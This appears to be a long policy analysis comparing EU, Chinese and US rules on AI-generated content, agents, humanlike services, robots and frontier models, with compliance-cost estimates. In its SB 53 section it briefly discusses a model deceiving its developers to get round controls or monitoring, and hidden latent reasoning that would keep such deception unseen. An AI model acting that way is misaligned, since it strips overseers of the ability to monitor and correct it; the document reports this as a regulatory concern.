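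The proposed controls also concern how agents behave. Officials are to define which decisions only a user may make, which an agent may make with permission, and which it may make alone. Users keep the final say. In important settings, the government wants records that let someone trace and verify what an agent did. Agents in sensitive sectors could face registration, testing and product recalls, while agents for entertainment and office work would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

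Controls like these would fill much of the gap that the labelling rules leave, but the Opinions are a policy document and set no penalties of their own. Much of the text consists of measures for officials to "explore" or "research". Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

Some of the follow-up has been quick. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported in June on a national standard that gives agents digital identities. If companies adopt it widely, it could help investigators trace messages between agents, which a content label can't do. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in November a government research institute led 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, in signing a pact on agents that includes verification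 and security measures. The pact is self-regulation, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if keeping its commitments became expensive.

### Rules on humanlike services

China has binding rules on AI companions. The Interim Measures on humanlike interactive services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating.

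The Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered emotional interaction "through text, images, audio, video and other means". The final definition drops that list, as the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) shows. The maker of a companion robot that communicated mostly by touch and gesture might have argued that the draft's list didn't cover it. With the list gone, the maker would have to argue about the relationship between the robot and its user.

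*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Han Kun, describes the duties of providers of humanlike AI services. A provider must disclose that the service is AI and respond when a user seems to be in danger. It must not encourage emotional dependence, manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or offer children virtual partners or relatives. A safety assessment is required when a provider launches a humanlike feature, and when its service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

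Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. That boundary may be hard to draw, since people can become attached to a work assistant too. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures' definitions and proposes a general definition backed by a list.

Some companies withdrew products before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the customised agents in Doubao and Qwen by 15 July, and Tencent removed a similar feature in June, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). These agents were closer to chatbot characters than to the browser agent described earlier, and some users complained about losing long-term companions.

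This is better evidence that developers respond to AI scope rules than anything Yew and colleagues had in 2025. Three competitors dropped similar features within weeks of one another, just before a rule on those features took effect. Their motive still isn't certain. Doubao told users it was making a "product adjustment", and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies might also be cutting investment in features with limited commercial prospects. Qwen also closed its wider agent function, though the exemption for work assistants suggests the rule didn't require it to close all of it.

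The companies removed what the rule covered, and there is no sign that they rebuilt it in a form that was harder to see.

### Rules on robots

In early 2026, China's industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI with a physical body). It covers parts, complete machines, uses, safety and ethics. Lawyers at Han Kun link it to practical matters such as collision protection and emergency stops, which apply to a robot whether or not it generates content.

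Ethics review may matter more for hidden capability. Under trial measures that ten government departments issued in April 2026, outside experts must review certain projects after the developer's own review. These include developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health, and Han Kun's lawyers think some industrial robots could qualify. The requirement would apply equally to a robot that plans in latent representations and one that draws its plans. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether a system is controllable and explainable, which a developer might find harder to show if the robot's plans were unreadable.

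A project can skip the review's expert stage if another approval process already covers ethics. Han Kun's lawyers also say that China has yet to settle who is liable when a robot's own decision causes harm, and that it lacks practical guidance on robots that constantly record people's homes.

### Enforcement

The regulator has repeatedly enforced the labelling rules. In November 2025, it summoned the operators of a batch of apps over missing labels, ordered corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported in February that 13,421 accounts had been penalised and more than 543,000 items removed in a campaign against unlabelled content.

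In April 2026, nearly eight months after the rules took effect, the regulator penalised those responsible for three ByteDance services that had failed to label content properly: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. Reuters reported that the regulator gave no details of the penalties. ByteDance is one of China's biggest AI developers and the labels are simple, so the failure probably had more to do with low priority than with technical difficulty.

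Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign also targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children, so many of these cases may not have involved labels. The regulator said that Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots had strengthened their labelling. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from such counts, because they leave out content that regulators never checked.

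An earlier phase of the same campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including agents, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). The agent cases Xinhua describes involved sexual or otherwise harmful material in cover images, profiles and dialogue. The regulator was penalising these agents for content people could see rather than for actions the agents took.

### The four example systems

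A chatbot has to label its answers, either in the text or with a notice that stays on the screen, and any file a user exports must carry a label too. If the chatbot offers continuing companionship, it also has duties under the humanlike-service rules. Those duties don't apply to a customer service bot, but it still has to label what it generates.

A video generator must put a written label on each video's opening frame and another label in the metadata. If a customer asks, the provider may leave out the written label, provided that its user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months, and it must still include the metadata label.

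The browser agent is the hardest to classify. The Measures don't exclude source code, short strings or messages between programs, so a click written as a string of characters literally counts as AI-generated text. This makes little practical difference, because the command can't mislead the public, who never see it, and it usually isn't saved as a file. An e-mail from the agent to the railway is ordinary generated text and probably needs a label. The Opinions suggest that the agent should also stay within the permissions its user has given it, such as when it pays for the ticket.

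A robot controller in a warehouse provides no online information service, so the labelling rules don't apply to it. Removing a video of the robot's planned movements wouldn't spare its developer any labelling duty, unless the video was part of an online service. Safety standards could apply with or without the video, and so could ethics review if the robot was autonomous enough and worked near people.

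If the firm imagined earlier replaced its written share tips with automatic trades, it would avoid only a short label at the top of each answer. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance to face much stricter testing, auditing and registration. If the government makes those plans binding, the firm's new duties would be more demanding than the labelling it avoided.

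## What American laws and bills cover, and how the three regimes compare

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most of the binding American rules come from the states. Two California laws treat output very differently. The AI Transparency Act requires marks on pictures, video and sound. SB 53 applies to developers of very large models and, on the form of a model's output, mainly requires disclosure.

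### A definition wider than its duties

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines a generative AI system as one that can generate "derived synthetic content, including text, images, video, and audio" with the structure and characteristics of its training data, but the duties in the act mention only images, video and audio. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, therefore concludes that the requirements don't apply to AI-generated text.

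A company whose model produces only text fits the definition, so the act, read literally, requires it to offer the free verification tool described earlier. That tool checks only pictures, video and sound, so it would always report that the content did not come from the company's model. A regulator is unlikely to insist on such a tool.

The definition may also cover some robots, because the word "including" leaves its list open. A controller trained on recordings of a mechanical arm produces new movements structured much like the recorded ones, and a lawyer could call those movements derived synthetic content. But the controller produces no picture, video or sound, so its developer would have nothing to mark.

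The act calls the required mark a latent disclosure, meaning one hidden from ordinary view. The term is unrelated to latent representations. The mark contains the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

### Limits that lasted eight weeks

The act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, moved the start to 2 August, the day the EU's marking duty began to apply. Besides setting a threshold of a million monthly users, the act at first excluded products that provided only video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences" not created by users.

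SB 1000 took effect on 30 September. It removed the threshold and narrowed the exclusion to video games (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

"Interactive experiences" was probably the easiest of the old exclusions to exploit. A company selling AI-generated tours of imaginary houses could have argued that a tour was an interactive experience. It could now try calling the tour a game, but the exclusion covers only products made up entirely of games that users didn't create. A product that turns a customer's typed description into a tour probably wouldn't qualify.

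Legislators seem to have expected some companies to misdescribe their products. SB 1000 exempts assistive technology until 2029, and a company that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, compared with the ordinary $5,000. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an ordinary breach lasting 365 days could cost $1.825 million.

The rules on licensing are weaker. If a developer knows that a customer has altered a licensed system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the customer's authorisation or send a notice. The customer then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But according to the text of SB 1000 hosted by CalMatters, the developer doesn't have to monitor or investigate its customers. A developer can therefore avoid learning that a customer's marks are missing.

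### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

More companies come under the act in stages. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for information about the origin of content they distribute. Another amendment signed on 30 September, whose text is in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires these companies to show users whether that information identifies the content as AI-generated or recorded by a device. The companies may ignore marks that don't follow a widely adopted standard.

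From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed a hidden mark in recordings by default, as far as technically feasible. A newspaper could then show that a photograph came from a camera if somebody dismissed it as a fake.

These additions apply the law to more companies but not to more kinds of output. A platform can check an uploaded video for a mark, but when an AI agent likes a post, there is no picture or sound to mark.

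Another rule, also starting in 2027, bars hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative system that leaves out the required marks. This rule comes closer to rewarding developers for hiding something. Suppose a laboratory publishes a robot model that generates a short video of each movement before making it. If Californians can download the model, it is probably a publicly accessible system that generates video, so the video needs a mark. If the laboratory removes the video decoder, there is no video to mark, and the robot may move just as before.

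The incentive is small because adding a mark should usually take less work than training a network to do without video. But a laboratory already undecided about publishing the decoder would have one more reason not to.

California's SB 1000 may deal better than EU law with a company that sends users latent data instead of a finished picture. The bill lists "file format conversions" among the minor modifications that don't count as creating or altering content. If decoding is a format conversion, the company's model created the picture, and the company has to mark it. The company would argue that the decoder created the picture. Legislators presumably had ordinary image files in mind when they wrote the list, so a court might not extend it this far.

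### What "generality of output" means

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to foundation models. The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as models trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, and its developer has duties under the act. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million have more duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

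The act doesn't define "generality of output". The phrase plausibly refers to variety in what a model produces, whatever form the output takes. It can hardly require several output modalities, because a very capable model that only wrote text would then fall outside the law. If the phrase does mean variety, the robot model discussed earlier, which folds towels and stacks shelves, could be as general in its movements as a chatbot is in its text.

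A developer could argue, much as under EU law, that all those movements are one kind of output. A model has to meet all three parts of the definition, so a controller that failed this part would be outside SB 53 even if its training used 10²⁷ operations.

Converting an existing model is less likely to avoid SB 53, which counts the computing power used for the original training and for any later modification by the developer. If a company trains a language model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²⁴ to turn it into a robot controller, the controller's total is 2.01 × 10²⁶. The company also remains a frontier developer because it trained the original model. Dropping text might help the company argue that the controller lacks generality, but it wouldn't reduce the compute count.

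The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "foundation model", which contains the phrase about output, though the department could presumably raise it anyway.

### Actions and hidden reasoning under SB 53

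SB 53 defines catastrophic risk largely by what a model does. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts could fit this description even if it sent no text to anyone.

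The act also covers a developer's internal use of its models, so a developer can't avoid the law by keeping a model away from customers. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models.

Hidden reasoning is harder to cover. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, so the deadline may never start if a developer can't read the model's reasoning and misses the deception.

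Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish the model's "modalities of output", languages and intended uses. If leading models stopped producing text and produced only actions, these reports would show the change. They would show much less about a move to latent reasoning, which needn't change the form of the answer.

The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits planned for 2030. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to opponents' concerns. If the leading developers were among those opponents, this fits Wu's expectation that well-organised companies try to change a law before they redesign a product.

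### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to large developers of frontier models, and both take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

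Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to a law firm's briefing, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could be useful where the public can't see what a model is able to do.

Developers can't avoid these duties just by switching a chatbot from text to actions. But the laws leave out most companies. A small firm that builds a browser agent on another company's model doesn't have the duties of a large frontier developer, even if its agent regularly spends customers' money.

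### Federal rules on content

Congress has legislated on one narrow kind of AI content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic computer-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act is an example of the kind of rule discussed earlier, where the output itself is the harm.

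The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give people rights over realistic digital copies of their voice or appearance. An agent that imitated someone on the phone could produce such a copy, but one that only copied the person's shopping habits would not, even though shops might be just as convinced that they were dealing with that person.

The AI Labeling Act, a broader bill that Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced in 2023, would have required clear labels on AI-generated content and notices on chatbots. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

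Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would ban AI systems based on what they can do. It covers superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, so hiding an ability inside latent representations wouldn't make a system legal. Someone would still have to find the ability, and a broad list of traits could cover systems that nobody intended to ban. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

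Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that there were dozens of AI bills across both chambers of Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules.

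The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that none of the main federal attempts had yet become a statute. States kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) described in June.

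Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which had a use trigger and covered AI that helped make important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notices. An advocacy group complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, but Colorado's experience shows that a law without an output trigger can still lose much of its force.

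Several congressional proposals would also override state laws:

- Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House proposal in June.
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.
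- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act could make American law depend more on the type of output. Its three areas closely match the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which apply to a model whether it produces text or takes actions. Those areas don't obviously include marks on images and audio. If the bill overrode the existing frontier laws and replaced them with only weak federal duties, California's content rule would stay in force, but the rules best suited to agents would be lost.

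That may not happen, because the bill would keep state rules for companies that use AI and laws that apply to everyone. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November revision would also let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Deciding which law was more protective could be difficult if one required audits and the other required faster incident reports.

### The three regimes side by side

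The table compares the main duties for the four example systems. The American column covers California's AI Transparency Act and the safety law that applies to robots.

| System | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Disclose that it is an AI; mark most text | Label text | No mark on text |
| Video generator | Mark video; probably disclose that it is an AI | Label video visibly and in metadata | Put a hidden mark in video; offer a free checking tool |
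| Browser agent | Disclose that it is an AI; mark e-mails but not clicks | Label e-mails; in practice, no label on clicks | No mark on e-mails or clicks |
| Robot controller | No mark; machinery law covers safety | No label; safety standards and sometimes ethics review | No mark; workplace-safety and product-liability law |

All three regimes impose duties relating to the video generator. None of their content rules cover the robot controller, though safety law still applies to it. The EU has gone furthest towards helping accident investigators, with the record-keeping requirements planned under its machinery law.

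SB 53 could cover the controller's developer, but only if its model were very large and general. Training a robot model with a few billion parameters probably takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The regimes differ most on text. The EU requires a fake news article written by a chatbot to be marked, and China requires it to be labeled, while California requires nothing. The California Senate quotes the chairs of a European working group on the marking code as saying that Europe's rules are "aligned" with California's. That description is fair for pictures and sound, but not for text.

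All three regimes effectively leave a browser agent's clicks unmarked, but their other duties differ. The EU's disclosure duty applies when the agent deals with people. China's planned controls on agents aren't yet binding. California's SB 1001 has since 2019 banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It could apply to an agent that poses as a human while haggling by e-mail, but not to one that books a train without deceiving anyone.

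The training-compute thresholds for underlying models also differ by a factor of a thousand. The EU's test for general-purpose models begins at 10²³ FLOP, and SB 53 begins at 10²⁶. If a browser agent runs on a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the model's provider has documentation duties in Europe but none under SB 53. A developer that wanted to avoid California's frontier rules would gain more from keeping its training run below the threshold than from changing what the model produces.

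The firm imagined earlier, which replaced written share tips with automatic trades, would not avoid any marking under California's AI Transparency Act by switching, because the Act never required it to mark the tips. In the EU and China, the switch would let it avoid marking or labelling the text.

This difference would suit the comparison between countries suggested earlier. If the burden of marking text leads developers to replace it with actions, products should drop written answers in Europe sooner than in California. The best test would be products that already differ between the two markets.

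## Whether the cost of compliance is large enough to change a design

A company that wants to avoid a content rule has to pay engineers to rebuild its product, and it may lose customers who liked the old version. The redesign pays only if staying under the rule would cost even more:

compliance + expected fines + delay > redesign + profit lost with the old output

The cost of compliance here includes only the compliance costs that a redesign would remove. If the new version still needs testing and documentation, those costs don't count, because the company pays them either way.

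### Two products

Suppose two small companies each have an annual turnover of €12 million and an annual profit of €2.4 million. One sells a video generator. The other sells an AI subscription manager, which reviews the software a client pays for and can either write a report on which subscriptions to cancel or cancel them itself.

The table compares the costs over three years, in which each company would normally make €7.2 million. The EU's maximum fine for a small firm with this turnover is €360,000 (3%). Everything else is an assumption, including the 5% chance of being fined.

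| Over three years | Video generator | Subscription manager |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance that a redesign would remove | €500,000 | €60,000 |
| Expected fine (5% of €360,000) | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Profit lost to delay | €200,000 (one month) | €0 |
| Total cost of staying under the rule | €718,000 | €78,000 |
| Redesign | €1,000,000 | €40,000 |
| Profit lost with the old output | €7,200,000 (all of it) | €72,000 (1%) |
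| Total cost of leaving | €8,200,000 | €112,000 |

The video generator's customers are paying for video, so the company couldn't sell a version without it. Compliance would have to cost about €8 million, sixteen times the assumed figure, before redesigning the product looked better than complying. At that cost, the company would be losing money in Europe and would probably stop selling there.

The subscription manager is a much closer case. Complying is €34,000 cheaper than redesigning, but if dropping the reports reduced profit by 0.5% instead of 1%, redesigning would be €2,000 cheaper. If the company hadn't built anything yet, it would have no redesign to pay for, and the version that only cancels would be €6,000 cheaper than complying.

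These differences are small enough for other costs to outweigh them. An agent that cancels the wrong subscription could lose a client, and many clients will want a written record of what it did. The incentive matters mainly for new products whose users hardly care about the written output.

### What the marking code requires

The table assumes that marking text is much cheaper than marking video. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives some support for this. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets the marking duty in Article 50(2). The Commission says a company that doesn't sign has to persuade national authorities that its own methods are adequate.

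Pictures, audio and video generally need two layers of marking. The first is metadata with a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp, so that tampering can be detected. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove than metadata. A company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two layers together.

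Text in a PDF or Word file needs both metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) doesn't need one.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how a text watermark works. When several next words would do, the model slightly favours the ones that a secret key picks out. A detector with the same key counts how often those words appear. The method adds no tokens to the text, but it works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in code or short factual answers.

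The company also has to offer a free detector. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge journalists, researchers or the authorities. A company may restrict a detector for plain text to verified experts, because the results can be misleading. By 2 February 2027, signatories' watermark detectors must be interoperable. Signatories can do this, for example, by putting a public signpost in the content that shows which company's detector to use.

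The remaining duties are mostly routine. The company tests its marks before release and regularly afterwards, documents how it complies, and trains the relevant staff.

A small company can buy most of what it needs to comply. It may rely on marks, detectors and test results from its model supplier or a specialist, although it remains legally responsible. If the subscription manager ran on a model that already watermarked its text, the company would mainly pay for legal advice and paperwork, and the €60,000 estimate might be too high.

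To stay under the 200-token threshold, a company could easily cut a sentence from a 220-token answer, or split a long answer into several short messages and hope that regulators counted each one separately. But either change would save almost nothing if the supplier's model marked the text anyway.

Another exception covers some physical products that generate content in a closed environment, mainly to instruct their users. These products need only one layer of marking if they prevent the content from leaving that environment. The warehouse robot imagined earlier, which shows operators a video of its next movement, might qualify if the exemption for industrial output didn't already spare it from marking.

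Keeping the video saves the maker only the cost of one layer of marking, so the rule gives the maker a weak reason to block anyone from exporting it. But an investigator might want a copy after an accident, so the content rule slightly rewards making output harder to inspect.

### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

Discussions of the AI Act often use much larger figures. Yew and colleagues write that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%, and they treat this as a reason for firms to look for loopholes.

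The €400,000 estimate has two citations. One is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which can't contain an estimate for the AI Act because the Commission proposed the Act four years later. The other is *Voices from the Frontline* (Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, 2024), an interview study of 21 companies. Those companies viewed the Act positively overall, though they wanted more staff and information to deal with it.

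The estimate that a typical small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000 comes from a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller gave that warning when announcing the report in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The center belongs to what Tech Monitor called a "pro-industry US think tank".

Mueller had taken the numbers from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission, and CEPS objected to how Mueller used them. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study estimated that a quality management system (a company's procedures for controlling how it designs and checks its products) would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and another €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thinks Mueller probably just added €330,000 and €71,400, which gives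 €401,400.

A company would pay that much only if it had no quality management system, and compliance would cost less for its later products. The requirement also applies only to providers of high-risk systems, whereas Mueller's announcement described a firm that deploys one.

The Commission left these systems out of its own impact assessment. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including them would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one. A company that makes medical scanners probably does, but this is a poor answer for a start-up with five employees, and CEPS itself accepts that the costs matter for small firms.

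The 17% figure comes from the same study and also applies to a company that does none of what the Act requires as part of its normal business. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. If those systems cost about as much as others, compliance would add about 1.7% to total AI spending (0.10 × 17%). CEPS thinks Mueller arrived at an estimate of more than €30 billion by applying the 17% to all AI investment. Yew and colleagues are more careful, giving 17% as a maximum and only for affected projects.

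The true cost could still be higher than CEPS estimated. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) points out that Mueller's total excludes effects that are hard to price, such as investors avoiding European start-ups. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on Mueller's criticisms of it. None of these estimates covers the cost of marking, because they all concern the 2021 proposal and lawmakers added the marking duty later.

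The €400,000 and the 17% apply to high-risk uses, whatever the type of output. Switching from text to actions would therefore save only the cost of marking, which is probably much smaller.

If lawmakers had attached the heavier duties to text output and compliance cost €400,000, staying under the rule would cost the subscription manager €418,000, while redesigning to avoid it would cost €112,000. The company would gain by redesigning even if it lost 5% of its profit along with the reports. This is a good reason not to attach expensive duties to a form of output, which EU law mostly avoids doing.

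The Commission's test for general-purpose models is the main exception, because a very large model that produced only actions might avoid the duties to evaluate safety and report incidents. But a developer that removed language output from a leading chatbot's model would lose nearly all its customers, so, as with the video generator, it would lose more money than it saved. A robot company that never sold text would more plausibly have an incentive to leave language out.

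### Companies that marked their output

Many companies weren't marking their output before the law required it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%.

Rijsbosch and colleagues give reasons for and against marking that are unrelated to fines. Customers often want pictures with no sign of AI, visible or not. But models can get worse when developers train them on AI-generated material, and a mark helps a large company keep its own pictures out of its training data.

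Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, before the EU duty applied. Anthropic's timing fits the law much better. Nemecek and colleagues report that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026, the day the duty began, watermarks all the text it generates, and users can't turn this off. This is the clearest response to an output trigger so far, and Anthropic complied by continuing to generate text and marking it.

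Anthropic didn't use the exemption for source code in the Commission's guidelines. Its announcement covers all generated text, perhaps because separating code from other text would be more trouble than marking both.

Some customers were angry, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. Within a week, a program advertised as removing the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

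A common complaint was that the watermark would make generated code worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested the openly available version of the method on two open models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on Claude, because Anthropic hasn't released matching outputs with and without the mark.

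Losing customers who dislike marks could cost more than the engineering. If a watermark drove away 1% of the subscription manager's business, the company would lose €72,000, more than the assumed cost of compliance. Adding that loss to the left-hand side of the condition would make a version without text more attractive. But competitors that write text for Europeans have the same duty, so unhappy customers have few lawful alternatives.

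### Who signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section of the marking code, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as organisations not usually considered AI companies, such as Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. The list doesn't include the image company Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs, or SpaceX, which owns xAI.

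A company that hasn't signed the code may still be meeting the duty. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google on its watermarking technology. PPC Land (2026) reports that non-signatories may simply face more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove that a company's marks work, since there are no common benchmarks yet and companies will start by testing their marks themselves (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

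In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models, citing legal uncertainty, but a year later it signed the separate marking code, as PPC Land reports. Google signed both, while warning that more complexity could harm Europe's competitiveness. Meta may have found marking cheaper or easier to understand than the duties on models. Whatever the reason, its willingness to sign the marking code after refusing the other suggests that it isn't eager to stop producing content.

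Companies could also influence the marking code before it was final, because the experts who wrote it took comments from industry and others over several rounds. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, describes several requirements that became softer. Fingerprinting and logging, two ways for a company to recognise content it has generated, became optional. A publicly readable watermark, mandatory in the second draft, became one of several ways to make detectors interoperable.

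That last requirement became stricter overall because it now has a deadline. The comparison doesn't show who asked for which change, but commenting on a draft costs far less than rebuilding a product, which fits Wu's point about lobbying.

### Delays, withdrawals and redesigns

Delay may be a bigger cost than marking. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays because of regulation. Average annual losses ranged from €94,000 to €322,000 per firm. The AI Act doesn't apply within the UK, so the survey probably reflects the burden of regulation in general. The reported figures also don't link the delays to the type of output.

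Meta appears at first to have withheld AI models from the EU because of their modality. In July 2024, it said it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models there, and its licence for Llama 3.2 that September withheld the versions that could read images but allowed the text-only ones.

But both kinds of model produced text and differed in the inputs they accepted, so a rule triggered by output type would have treated them the same. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, and press reports at the time traced the dispute to data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. Meta withheld the models rather than redesigning them to produce something else.

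The shutdown of customised agents in China, described earlier, was also a withdrawal. The rule that took effect soon afterwards applies to services that interact emotionally with users, regardless of whether the output is text, pictures or sound.

OpenAI took a different course in 2024, building a text watermark but not releasing it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI worried that people could remove the mark, that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text, and that the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing. The company kept selling unmarked text, which was lawful then, and has since signed the marking code.

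Most of these companies complied, and none replaced text or pictures with actions, messages between machines or latent reasoning to avoid a content rule. The worked example would lead us to expect this, since they sell content and marking it is fairly cheap. Their behavior is much weaker evidence about new products that never produced content, because a team that chooses actions from the start has nothing to withdraw and no earlier version to compare with the product.

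### What would show a redesign

The comparison between Europe and California suggested earlier would need numbers from before and after the marking duty began. Suppose written reports made up 80% of a product's output in both places, then fell to 65% in Europe and 75% in California, where text needs no mark. Whatever caused the 5-point drop in California probably affected Europe too, so the European rule might explain the other 10 points of Europe's 15-point drop.

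This comparison would miss companies that sell the same product everywhere. If a developer dropped written reports worldwide because of the European rule, both numbers would fall together. This seems to be a realistic problem, because Anthropic applied its watermark to every new model and gave users no way to turn it off.

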